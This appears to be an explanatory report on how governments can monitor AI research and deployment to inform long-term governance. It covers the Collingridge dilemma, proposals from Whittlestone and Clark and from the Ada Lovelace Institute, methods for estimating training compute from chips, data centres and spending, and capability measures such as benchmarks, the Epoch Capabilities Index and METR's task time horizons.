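# Monitoring AI research and deployment as a basis for long-term governance

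## Why governments would monitor AI before they know what rules it needs

AI monitoring means repeatedly collecting the same information about artificial intelligence so that people can see changes and act on them. The information may cover the research and money that go into AI systems, what the systems can do, who uses them, or the harm they cause. Universities, non-profit organisations, companies, statistical offices and international bodies all do some of this monitoring. Governments have much the same reason to want it as they do to want inflation figures. They must make policy on a large subject that changes quickly, and anecdotes are an unreliable basis for doing so.

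Much of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and to frontier developers, the companies that train them. Monitoring can help a government deal with the models already on sale. A more ambitious use is long-term governance, the rules and institutions meant to hold for AI systems much more capable than today's. Those systems do not exist, so anyone preparing for them can study only present systems, and how much that helps is an open question.

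### The dilemma of control

The difficulty is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

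Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but the car is very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge called the situation in 1908 the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and today's the "control horn". Late control is so hard because technologies become entrenched. Other technologies come to depend on the established one, so changing it means changing them too. People also come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how constituencies with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

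Collingridge's remedy was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and reversed cheaply. He did not believe that better forecasting would solve the problem. Monitoring is part of his remedy because people have to notice an error before they can correct it, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his advice to monitoring and the search for error. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, favour options with low fixed costs and rely less on experts paid by large organisations. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes in them take so long to undo. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, looks much like these technologies. A government that only monitored the industry, however closely, would be following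 only part of his advice.

Croy raises the objection that if nobody in 1908 could anticipate what cars would do to the air, nobody could have planned to measure air pollution or estimated what measuring it would cost. People can watch for errors only if they have some idea which errors to look for. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything that would follow from the electric car, but they could foresee far more than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. Monitoring is most useful when people know roughly what might go wrong but not how soon or how badly. Its usefulness for advanced AI therefore depends largely on whether that technology is more like the car of 1908 or the electric car of 1990.

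### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The best-known plan for having governments do this monitoring came from Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark was at Anthropic, a frontier developer he co-founded and the kind of company that governments would monitor. They argued that governments were repeatedly unprepared for developments in AI, including facial recognition, deepfakes, and biased vision and language systems, and that the usual response, convening experts, was too slow. Meanwhile, the field was producing large numbers of test scores, datasets and papers, and governments were making no systematic use of them.

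Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a stated question, and monitoring is repeating a measurement over time to detect changes and act on them. In 2018, for example, the Gender Shades project tested commercial facial recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both audits measured the systems at a single point in time. Companies keep updating these products after they sell them, so the results of an audit may soon be out of date. A government would be monitoring if it kept running the same test on the systems on the market.

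They would have governments track three things:

- **Deployed systems.** Officials would test products for bias, robustness and possible misuse. Where no test exists they would pay for one, for instance a set of recordings in regional accents to check speech recognition.
- **Research progress.** Analysts would count papers by field and follow scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They would also follow inputs such as money, data and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Inputs can sometimes give earlier warning than scores do.
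- **Maturity in chosen domains.** A health ministry might follow AI in medical diagnosis, and a security ministry software that attacks or defends other software without human help.

According to the paper, governments could use the results in six ways. They could check whether deployed systems comply with regulation. They could publish rankings, so that vendors compete to be the fairest or the most energy-efficient. They could establish agreed methods for impact assessment, which would stop industry from evaluating itself. They could also compare their own AI sector with other countries', steer research funding, and build early-warning systems for risks and opportunities. A fair part of this is industrial policy. Early warning is the most directly relevant to systems nobody has built yet.

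Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments examine what any customer could buy, and expressly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. This monitoring would therefore miss anything a developer runs only internally.

They also said the scheme was most likely to fail because a government would set up a measuring body with no good connection to the parts of government that make decisions, and the body would produce information that fit no particular decision. Their precaution was to start with small pilot projects, each for identified officials with a policy problem they already wanted to solve.

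Finally, they made predictions. If governments did not adopt the proposal, they expected to see some version of the following "over the coming years":

1. Private-sector interests will exploit the missing infrastructure for measurement and monitoring and deploy AI that has negative externalities (costs that fall on outsiders). Governments will lack the tools to address them.
2. The gap in information between government and the private sector will widen. Deployments will then surprise policymakers unpleasantly, and this will lead to hurried, imprecise and uninformed lawmaking.
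3. Other interests will fill the information gap. Most likely the private sector will fund bodies whose measurement and monitoring schemes fit narrow commercial interests and not broad civic ones.

These predictions are loose. They have no dates, "some version" could cover many outcomes, and they would be hard to score if a government adopted half the proposal. The prediction about private funding is probably the easiest to check, since it depends on who pays for the measuring.

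### The view from Britain in 2023

Clark (2023) wrote in *Information Markets and AI Development* that most governments were losing their grasp of AI just as companies were deploying it on a large scale. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined the UK government in detail in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) and concluded that it lacked the infrastructure and tools to track AI effectively. A UK government department supported the study.

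Other organizations were already doing some of the tracking. The Ada Lovelace Institute described seven existing efforts, only one of which, the European Commission's AI Watch, belonged to a public body. Stanford University's AI Index came out once a year and could become outdated between editions. Epoch, a non-profit research group, kept a live database of more than 500 models but depended on what developers chose to publish, and developers were publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute and training data, citing competition and safety.

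The institute therefore asked for more than Whittlestone and Clark had. It wanted mandatory, standardised disclosure from developers, with help from the cloud companies that rent out computing power. It also proposed three pilots: a national repository of AI harms, regular figures on computing use, and advance notice to government of large training runs. Within two years, proposals had moved from testing products on the market to informing governments about models before they are trained.

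The study also sorted regulators' tools by timing. *Ex ante* tools work before a system reaches the public. A regulatory sandbox, for example, lets a company try a product under supervision. *Ex post* tools, such as inspections and incident reports, work afterwards. Both kinds require resources, which can be hard to estimate. Almost two thirds of the financial regulators interviewed for a UN-backed study had badly underestimated what it would take to build and run their sandboxes. This is a modern example of Croy's point about unknown costs.

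### Near-term and long-term

Most of what these proposals would measure already exists, in products or in research. Whether measuring it would help with much more capable systems relates to an old dispute in AI policy between people focused on "near-term" problems and people focused on "long-term" ones. Near-term problems are those that society already faces or soon will, such as privacy, biased algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars. Long-term problems are those that far more advanced systems might bring, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad abilities at or above human level. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists". Some presentists thought the futurists were a distraction from real problems, while some futurists thought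 long-term problems were far more important than any others.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide between the two sets of concerns a mistake. They argued that futurists should care about the research directions, policies and collaborations that people settle now, because these could shape long-term outcomes. They also argued that presentists could use futurists' forecasting and contingency planning.

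In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and writers switch between them. Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by date and long-term issues by the capability of the AI. This confusion causes the long-term effects of current systems to be overlooked. A biased algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality for decades, but neither the near-term nor the long-term camp would consider it part of its subject.

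The muddle also leads people to dispute claims their opponents didn't make. Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real dispute was about whether work on such risks today is important and can achieve anything. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the sceptical side when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Monitoring is one possible reply to Ng, provided that present systems hold information about later ones.

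The argument over whether to focus on current or long-term AI risks continues. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the outsized attention given to AGI and superintelligence while existing models urgently need governing. *Bridging the gap*, an article on the same divide, proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. Monitoring looks like a good candidate, since a campaigner against biased algorithms and a forecaster of superintelligence can both want a public body that tests AI systems. But they will not always want the same tests, and choosing what to measure could easily restart the dispute.

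In "long-term governance", then, "long-term" refers to capability and not to the calendar. If progress is fast, the long term could arrive quite soon.

### What the argument assumes

The case for monitoring AI now to guide later rules rests on three premises: later systems will grow out of present ones, people can measure the features that matter, and institutions will act on what they learn.

The case for early monitoring assumes continuity, meaning that future AI systems will develop from ones governments can already observe. Whittlestone and Clark point out that the AI technologies affecting society in 2021 had been in research for well over a decade, so governments could have anticipated them. They also cite scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it and so give a rough idea of models nobody has built yet. The assumption would be false if a new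 method produced abilities with no visible precursor in earlier systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned that more efficient training, more specialised models or a change of design could make compute a poorer sign of capability. An observer who extended the old trend line would then be wrong about later systems, even though they descended from present ones.

Early monitoring assumes that governments can measure what matters. To do so they need indicators, which are quantities people track because they think they reveal something that can't be observed directly, such as capability or risk. The assumption fails if nobody knows what to look for, as with air pollution in 1908. It also fails if an indicator doesn't reflect what it is supposed to measure. For example, a model can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the test questions. For a government, it fails too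 if the developer has the information but withholds it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. More research might show what to look for, and better tests might provide more reliable indicators, but getting developers to disclose information probably requires a law.

Monitoring may not influence decisions if the measuring body is detached from the people who make them. It can also fail in the way Collingridge described, where officials read and understand the evidence, but too many people and businesses already depend on the technology for officials to act on it. Competition between firms or states can have the same effect by narrowing the options anyone is willing to consider. One can test whether monitoring matters by looking for a decision that would have gone differently without the measurement.

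The premise that institutions will respond matters more than the premise of continuity. If only continuity fails, monitoring still helps to govern current systems, though it is no longer a guide to later ones. Monitoring would help little with either if institutions never responded.

### Early evidence and firm evidence

A leading indicator changes before the effect of interest and a lagging indicator changes after it, so the same measure can be either, depending on the effect. Business use of AI lags behind what the models can do, but it may lead changes in employment. An incident, in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it, comes too late to help the people it hurt but may come early enough to help prevent a larger one. The Collingridge dilemma recurs here on a smaller scale. Tracking spending on computing gives a government time to act but only a rough idea of what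 will follow, while a record of harm is much stronger evidence but arrives after some of the damage is done.

| Evidence | Who produces it | How quickly | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inputs: papers, compute, money | Universities, non-profits such as Epoch, investors | From live databases to yearly reports | Leads capability |
| Capability tests | Developers, academics, government testers | Around a model's release, sometimes before | Leads wide use and most harm |
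| Usage data | Statistical offices, survey teams, developers | With each survey or data release | Lags capability; may lead social effects |
| Developers' internal records | The developers themselves | At once inside the company; outside it, only on disclosure | Leads, if outsiders see them in time |
| Incident reports | Users, journalists, companies, regulators | Within days where a law sets a deadline; otherwise whenever somebody reports | Lags the harm; may lead its repetition |
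| Forecasts | Forecasting platforms, expert panels | Continuously, or with each survey | Leads by design, but records judgement and not observation |

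## Counting inputs: research papers, computing power, data centres and money

Building an AI system takes people, money, data and computing power, and much of this leaves public traces before the system exists. Universities publish papers, chip makers report sales, and a data centre that draws as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. That is why Whittlestone and Clark thought inputs could give early warning. Outsiders can also count many of these inputs without the developer's help, but the counts only measure effort, and outsiders still have to work out what that effort will produce.

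### Research papers

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. Analysts take a large database of papers, pick out those about AI with a program that sorts texts by subject, and count them by topic, country and institution. They also count citations as a rough sign of which papers other researchers found useful. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, counts about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013.

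Counts of papers by topic show what researchers are working on. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported in *The state of global AI research* that the number of articles on AI safety grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. A government could use figures like these to decide which research to fund. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that a jump in papers on using AI to attack computer systems might prompt a government to spend more on defence against such attacks.

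Counts by country get more attention and are harder to interpret. The table combines figures from Stanford HAI, ETO's *Research Almanac* (last updated in August 2026) and The Next Web (2026), a technology news site. "Notable models" are those that Epoch selects by hand for its database because they are state of the art, historically significant or highly cited.

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
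|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI articles, 2019–2024 | 25% | 14% | ETO |
| Share of the most-cited tenth of articles, 2019–2024 | 33% | 24% | ETO |
| Citations per article, 2019–2024 | 22.3 | 33.9 | ETO |
| Papers among the 100 most cited of 2024 | 41 | 46 | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 30 | 50 | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | The Next Web |

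Someone could pick a row to show that either China or the United States was ahead. The rows are also less reliable than they look. Stanford HAI could not assign 39.3% of the 2024 papers to any country, and thinks a change in the database's records probably caused the jump in that figure. Without those papers, China's share would be about 29% and the US share about 12%, fairly close to ETO's numbers. Record-keeping may also explain some of the three-percentage-point fall in the US share that year.

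For 2017 to 2022, ETO gave the United States 36% of the most-cited tenth of articles and China 31%, the reverse of the current order. The US share is now 24%, and that drop seems too large for two new years to explain, since the two periods share four years. Revisions to the database probably account for part of it. China does seem to have gained, since the balance among the 100 most-cited papers moved the same way after 2021, when the US had 64 of them and China 33, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

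ETO's *Documentation* sets out the counting rules. An article counts once for every country where one of its authors works, so an article by a professor from Chicago who now works in Tokyo counts for Japan. The database covers only articles with an English title or abstract, which leaves out much Chinese work, and it can't include unpublished military or commercial research. ETO tells users not to rely on the Almanac alone to judge which country is ahead.

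### Laboratories that no longer publish

Unpublished commercial research is the most serious of these gaps for tracking frontier models. For about a decade, large technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. That changed after ChatGPT was released. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

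The effect is visible in the counts. Industry had 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Yet it produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities working alone produced one. In ETO's ranking of companies by AI articles, State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, is seventh, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. A July 2026 preprint found that more than half of 317 AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) had never led a paper, according to the blog Roughly Daily, which cites a report in *Science*.

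Many companies now announce their results in blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, told *Science* that the place of publication matters less than whether companies release enough code, data or model weights for others to check and build on the work. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Without that code or a paper that describes the method, outsiders may see that a new model scores higher but not why, so they can't tell whether other developers could easily do the same.

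Missing reports can also create a false trend. Several of the largest developers have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). The counts that are reported have stayed near one trillion for three years, so someone who looked only at a chart of them might wrongly conclude that models had stopped growing.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

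Outsiders can often estimate training compute even when a developer keeps it secret. They can work from the model or from the hardware.

To work from the model, they need its parameters and the number of tokens it trained on. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It takes part in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. This gives the formula:

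training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those parameters. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the answer would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

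The hardware formula is:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%.

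These two examples describe different training runs. If a developer trained the 500-billion-parameter model on the 100,000-chip system, the run would take about 26 days. An observer who knew about the chips but assumed a 90-day run would overestimate the compute by a factor of about three and a half. When observers can use both methods on the same model, they can check one estimate against the other.

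When the information needed to estimate a model's compute directly is unavailable, Epoch may infer it from the model's benchmark scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, but the estimate can't serve as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the analyst assumed that relationship when making it.

Epoch's estimates are the main public series on training compute. Stanford HAI, which presents the series, reports that the compute used to train notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude and that industry models use the most. American models seem to use more than Chinese ones, but nobody can fully confirm this for recent years because the American developers haven't reported their figures.

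### Chips, data centres and power

Epoch also estimates the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The major chip designers had supplied about 17.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the total had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch inferred these figures from companies' revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, so the trend is more reliable than any single number. The total rose by only about half a million in the last quarter of 2025, after rising by 3.9 million the quarter before, but this slowdown more likely reflects incomplete data than a real collapse in supply.

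Counting chips would be simpler but misleading, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses in place of Nvidia's, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

The world supply of computing power doesn't show how much any one developer can use. For that, Epoch AI keeps data on clusters, groups of linked chips that can work together on one training run. In September 2026, it also released estimates of how much computing power five leading laboratories rent or use.

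The electrical capacity of the world's AI data centres reached about 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly enough for New York state at peak demand. This figure is an estimate rather than a metered total. Stanford HAI explains that it comes from multiplying the rated power of the chips sold, about 11.8 gigawatts, by roughly 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. The

 series on computing power also depends on chip sales, so the two would rise together even if the sales estimates were wrong, and neither confirms the other.

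Evidence about individual buildings is more independent. Epoch follows large data centres through satellite images, permits and company filings. Images show when construction starts and how much cooling equipment is on the site. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the site can use. Permits can show the size of the generators, and filings can give the owner, the customer or the planned opening date.

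An analyst can then estimate training compute from a site's power capacity. Suppose a site has a capacity of 175 megawatts and holds chips that draw 700 watts each, as the H100 does. With the same multiplier of 2.5, it has room for about 100,000 chips, the number in the worked example, and could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Each step adds error, and a mistake about the type of chip could change the estimate a lot. A satellite image also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

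Counting data centres is much less useful, because the count doesn't reflect their size. The United States has 5,427, Germany 529 and China 449, but Germany surely does not have more computing power than China.

### Money

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which own many of the largest data centres, publish theirs every quarter. The figures are a slower signal than satellite images, because they come out weeks after the quarter ends and a data centre may take much longer to start operating. They also combine spending on AI chips with spending on offices and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Their advantage is that listed companies must report them under accounting rules and face penalties for false statements. Companies also tend to announce how much they plan to spend next, which gives outsiders some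 warning.

Capital spending is less informative about developers that rent their computing power, because rent is a running cost. Estimates of total compute spending partly make up for this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

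Spending is still a poor measure of results. The United States had 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025 but released fewer than twice as many notable models. This is partly because private investment excludes government money and what large companies spend from their own profits.

### How good a guide is compute?

People track training compute because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. An exception is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. It was more capable than GPT-4.5, which came out months earlier, but Epoch estimated that it probably used less training compute.

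One reason is that developers now put a large share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, may make a huge number of attempts, and is rewarded by the training program when it succeeds. The formula that multiplies parameters by tokens omits most of this computation unless the analyst knows how much text the model generated and learned from, which developers rarely disclose.

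Inference, which means running a model after training, takes another large share of computing power. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) adds that developers can make a modest model much more capable by giving it tools and memory, and can compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. These gains may not show up in a model's training compute. Ansari concludes that training compute is still useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but that governance can't rely on it alone.

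A further complication is that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute, improves as they find better methods and cleaner data. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matched Grok 4 closely on several benchmarks with roughly a ninetieth of the parameters, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Some benchmarks overstate the ability of small models, so this doesn't show that the two are equal overall.

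Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency is improving, and the gap between their estimates compounds each year. Suppose a developer needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of ability today. If efficiency doubles every year, the same ability will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three years, just above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If efficiency triples every year, it will take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below that threshold. A regulator would need to know which rate was right to tell whether a fixed threshold would still cover models with the same ability.

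Public estimates of training compute are also becoming scarcer, and there appear to be none for the closed frontier models of 2026, the ones governments would most like to know about. This is a bigger practical problem than the disagreement over efficiency, because better research could narrow that disagreement, but only the developers can supply the missing facts about their training runs.

The best defence of compute as a measure is that, unlike benchmark performance, people can count it before a model exists. A large data centre is visible for months during construction, and somebody has to order the chips and connect the power. The stock of chips also limits all of a developer's computing, including reinforcement learning and inference. If developers move computing power from training to inference, an estimate for a single training run won't show the change, but the total will still include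 those chips.

The computing power a developer controls is probably a better early-warning indicator than the training compute of its latest model, because it sets a rough upper limit on what the developer could attempt next. It is a weaker guide to ability, since two companies with the same chips may build very different systems, and a small company with a better method may need far fewer chips.

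## Testing capabilities: benchmarks, time horizons and government evaluations

Chips and money show how much effort a developer can make, but finding out what a model can do requires giving it tasks and marking the results. Developers, academics, non-profit groups and government institutes all run such tests, and much of the debate about how fast AI is advancing is based on a few of these tests.

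### From tasks to a score

An evaluator produces a benchmark score by running a model on every task in a set, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, and reporting the share it gets right. The evaluator also decides how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. The same model can score very differently with a different harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and keeps track of what it has done.

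A benchmark score is usually an average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points out that an average doesn't show why a model succeeds, where it fails or whether its ability carries over to tasks outside the test. Two models that both score 60% might fail on quite different questions.

A benchmark also can't distinguish between the leading models if they all score close to zero or close to 100%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top scores approach the maximum, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. A government that wanted to follow progress for a decade would have to keep changing its test and find a way to compare the old scores with the new ones.

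### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address that problem. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. Not every model takes every test, but many take several, and Epoch uses these overlaps to work out which tests are harder. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder. Epoch can then compare a model that took only the second test with one that took only the first.

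To do this, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

For example, in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, has an ECI of 138.8 at its high reasoning setting and scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an ECI of 142.0 and scored 19%. A logistic curve through these two results rises from 10% to 90% over about 14 ECI points. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best models' ECI was rising by about 14 points a year, so a benchmark with a curve this steep would separate the leading models for only about a year before saturating. Epoch fits its own curves to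 far more than two results.

A single score can't rank people and models correctly on both visual puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Most people do well on the puzzles and little better than chance on the science questions, while many models do the reverse. The index is also biased towards tasks that a computer can mark, because its benchmarks are. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, used Anthropic's version of the index in a study of that company. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

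### How quickly models used up two hard tests

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. When the tier was released in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 98%.

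The two scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections explain little of the rise. If the same share of Tier 4 was faulty and no model could score on the faulty problems, 5% on the old test would equal about 9% on the sound problems.

In ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent has to explore unfamiliar games without instructions, work out their rules and goals, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored about 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026.

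In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Only the harness differed. The standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard run.

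The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Many news reports, including The Next Web's by its own admission, nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a gain of about 55 points.

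Both of Astra's scores are valid. Evaluators need to keep the harness constant to compare models or follow a trend, but they need the best harness available to find out what a determined user could get a model to do. A government will often want both kinds of information, and should expect the two scores to differ.

### METR's time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark can't rise above 100 and has no obvious meaning outside the test. METR's alternative is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

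1. METR assembles a suite of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds and others many hours. A computer can mark all of them.
2. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses other estimates, such as an expert's.
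3. Staff connect a model to a harness and adjust the set-up on a small separate group of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main suite, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. Analysts fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve also gives the horizon at 80%.

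The curve can take this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The base-2 logarithm counts how many times the length doubles between h and t.

In METR's older figures, for example, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The two horizons are log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 doublings apart. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41 per doubling.

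An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, which is log₂(480/289) ≈ 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(0.41 × 0.73)), or about 43%. The same calculation gives the other values here:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Because the curve is quite flat, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours still fails about 30% of one-hour tasks, and small errors in the success rate become large errors in the horizon. If Opus 4.5's true success rate at 289 minutes had been 55%, with the same slope, its horizon would have been about 410 minutes. METR's uncertainty range for the model's horizon was 110 to 1,268 minutes.

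The chance of success varies between eight-hour tasks, so the 43% does not apply to each one. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Agents are also usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, so the horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended.

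### How reliable the horizons are

In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress looked faster. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one.

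The starting date makes an even bigger difference. With the new estimates, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore also give the period and the set of tasks.

The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. METR's timings leave out people's failed attempts, and counting these raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR, however, thinks its timings are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

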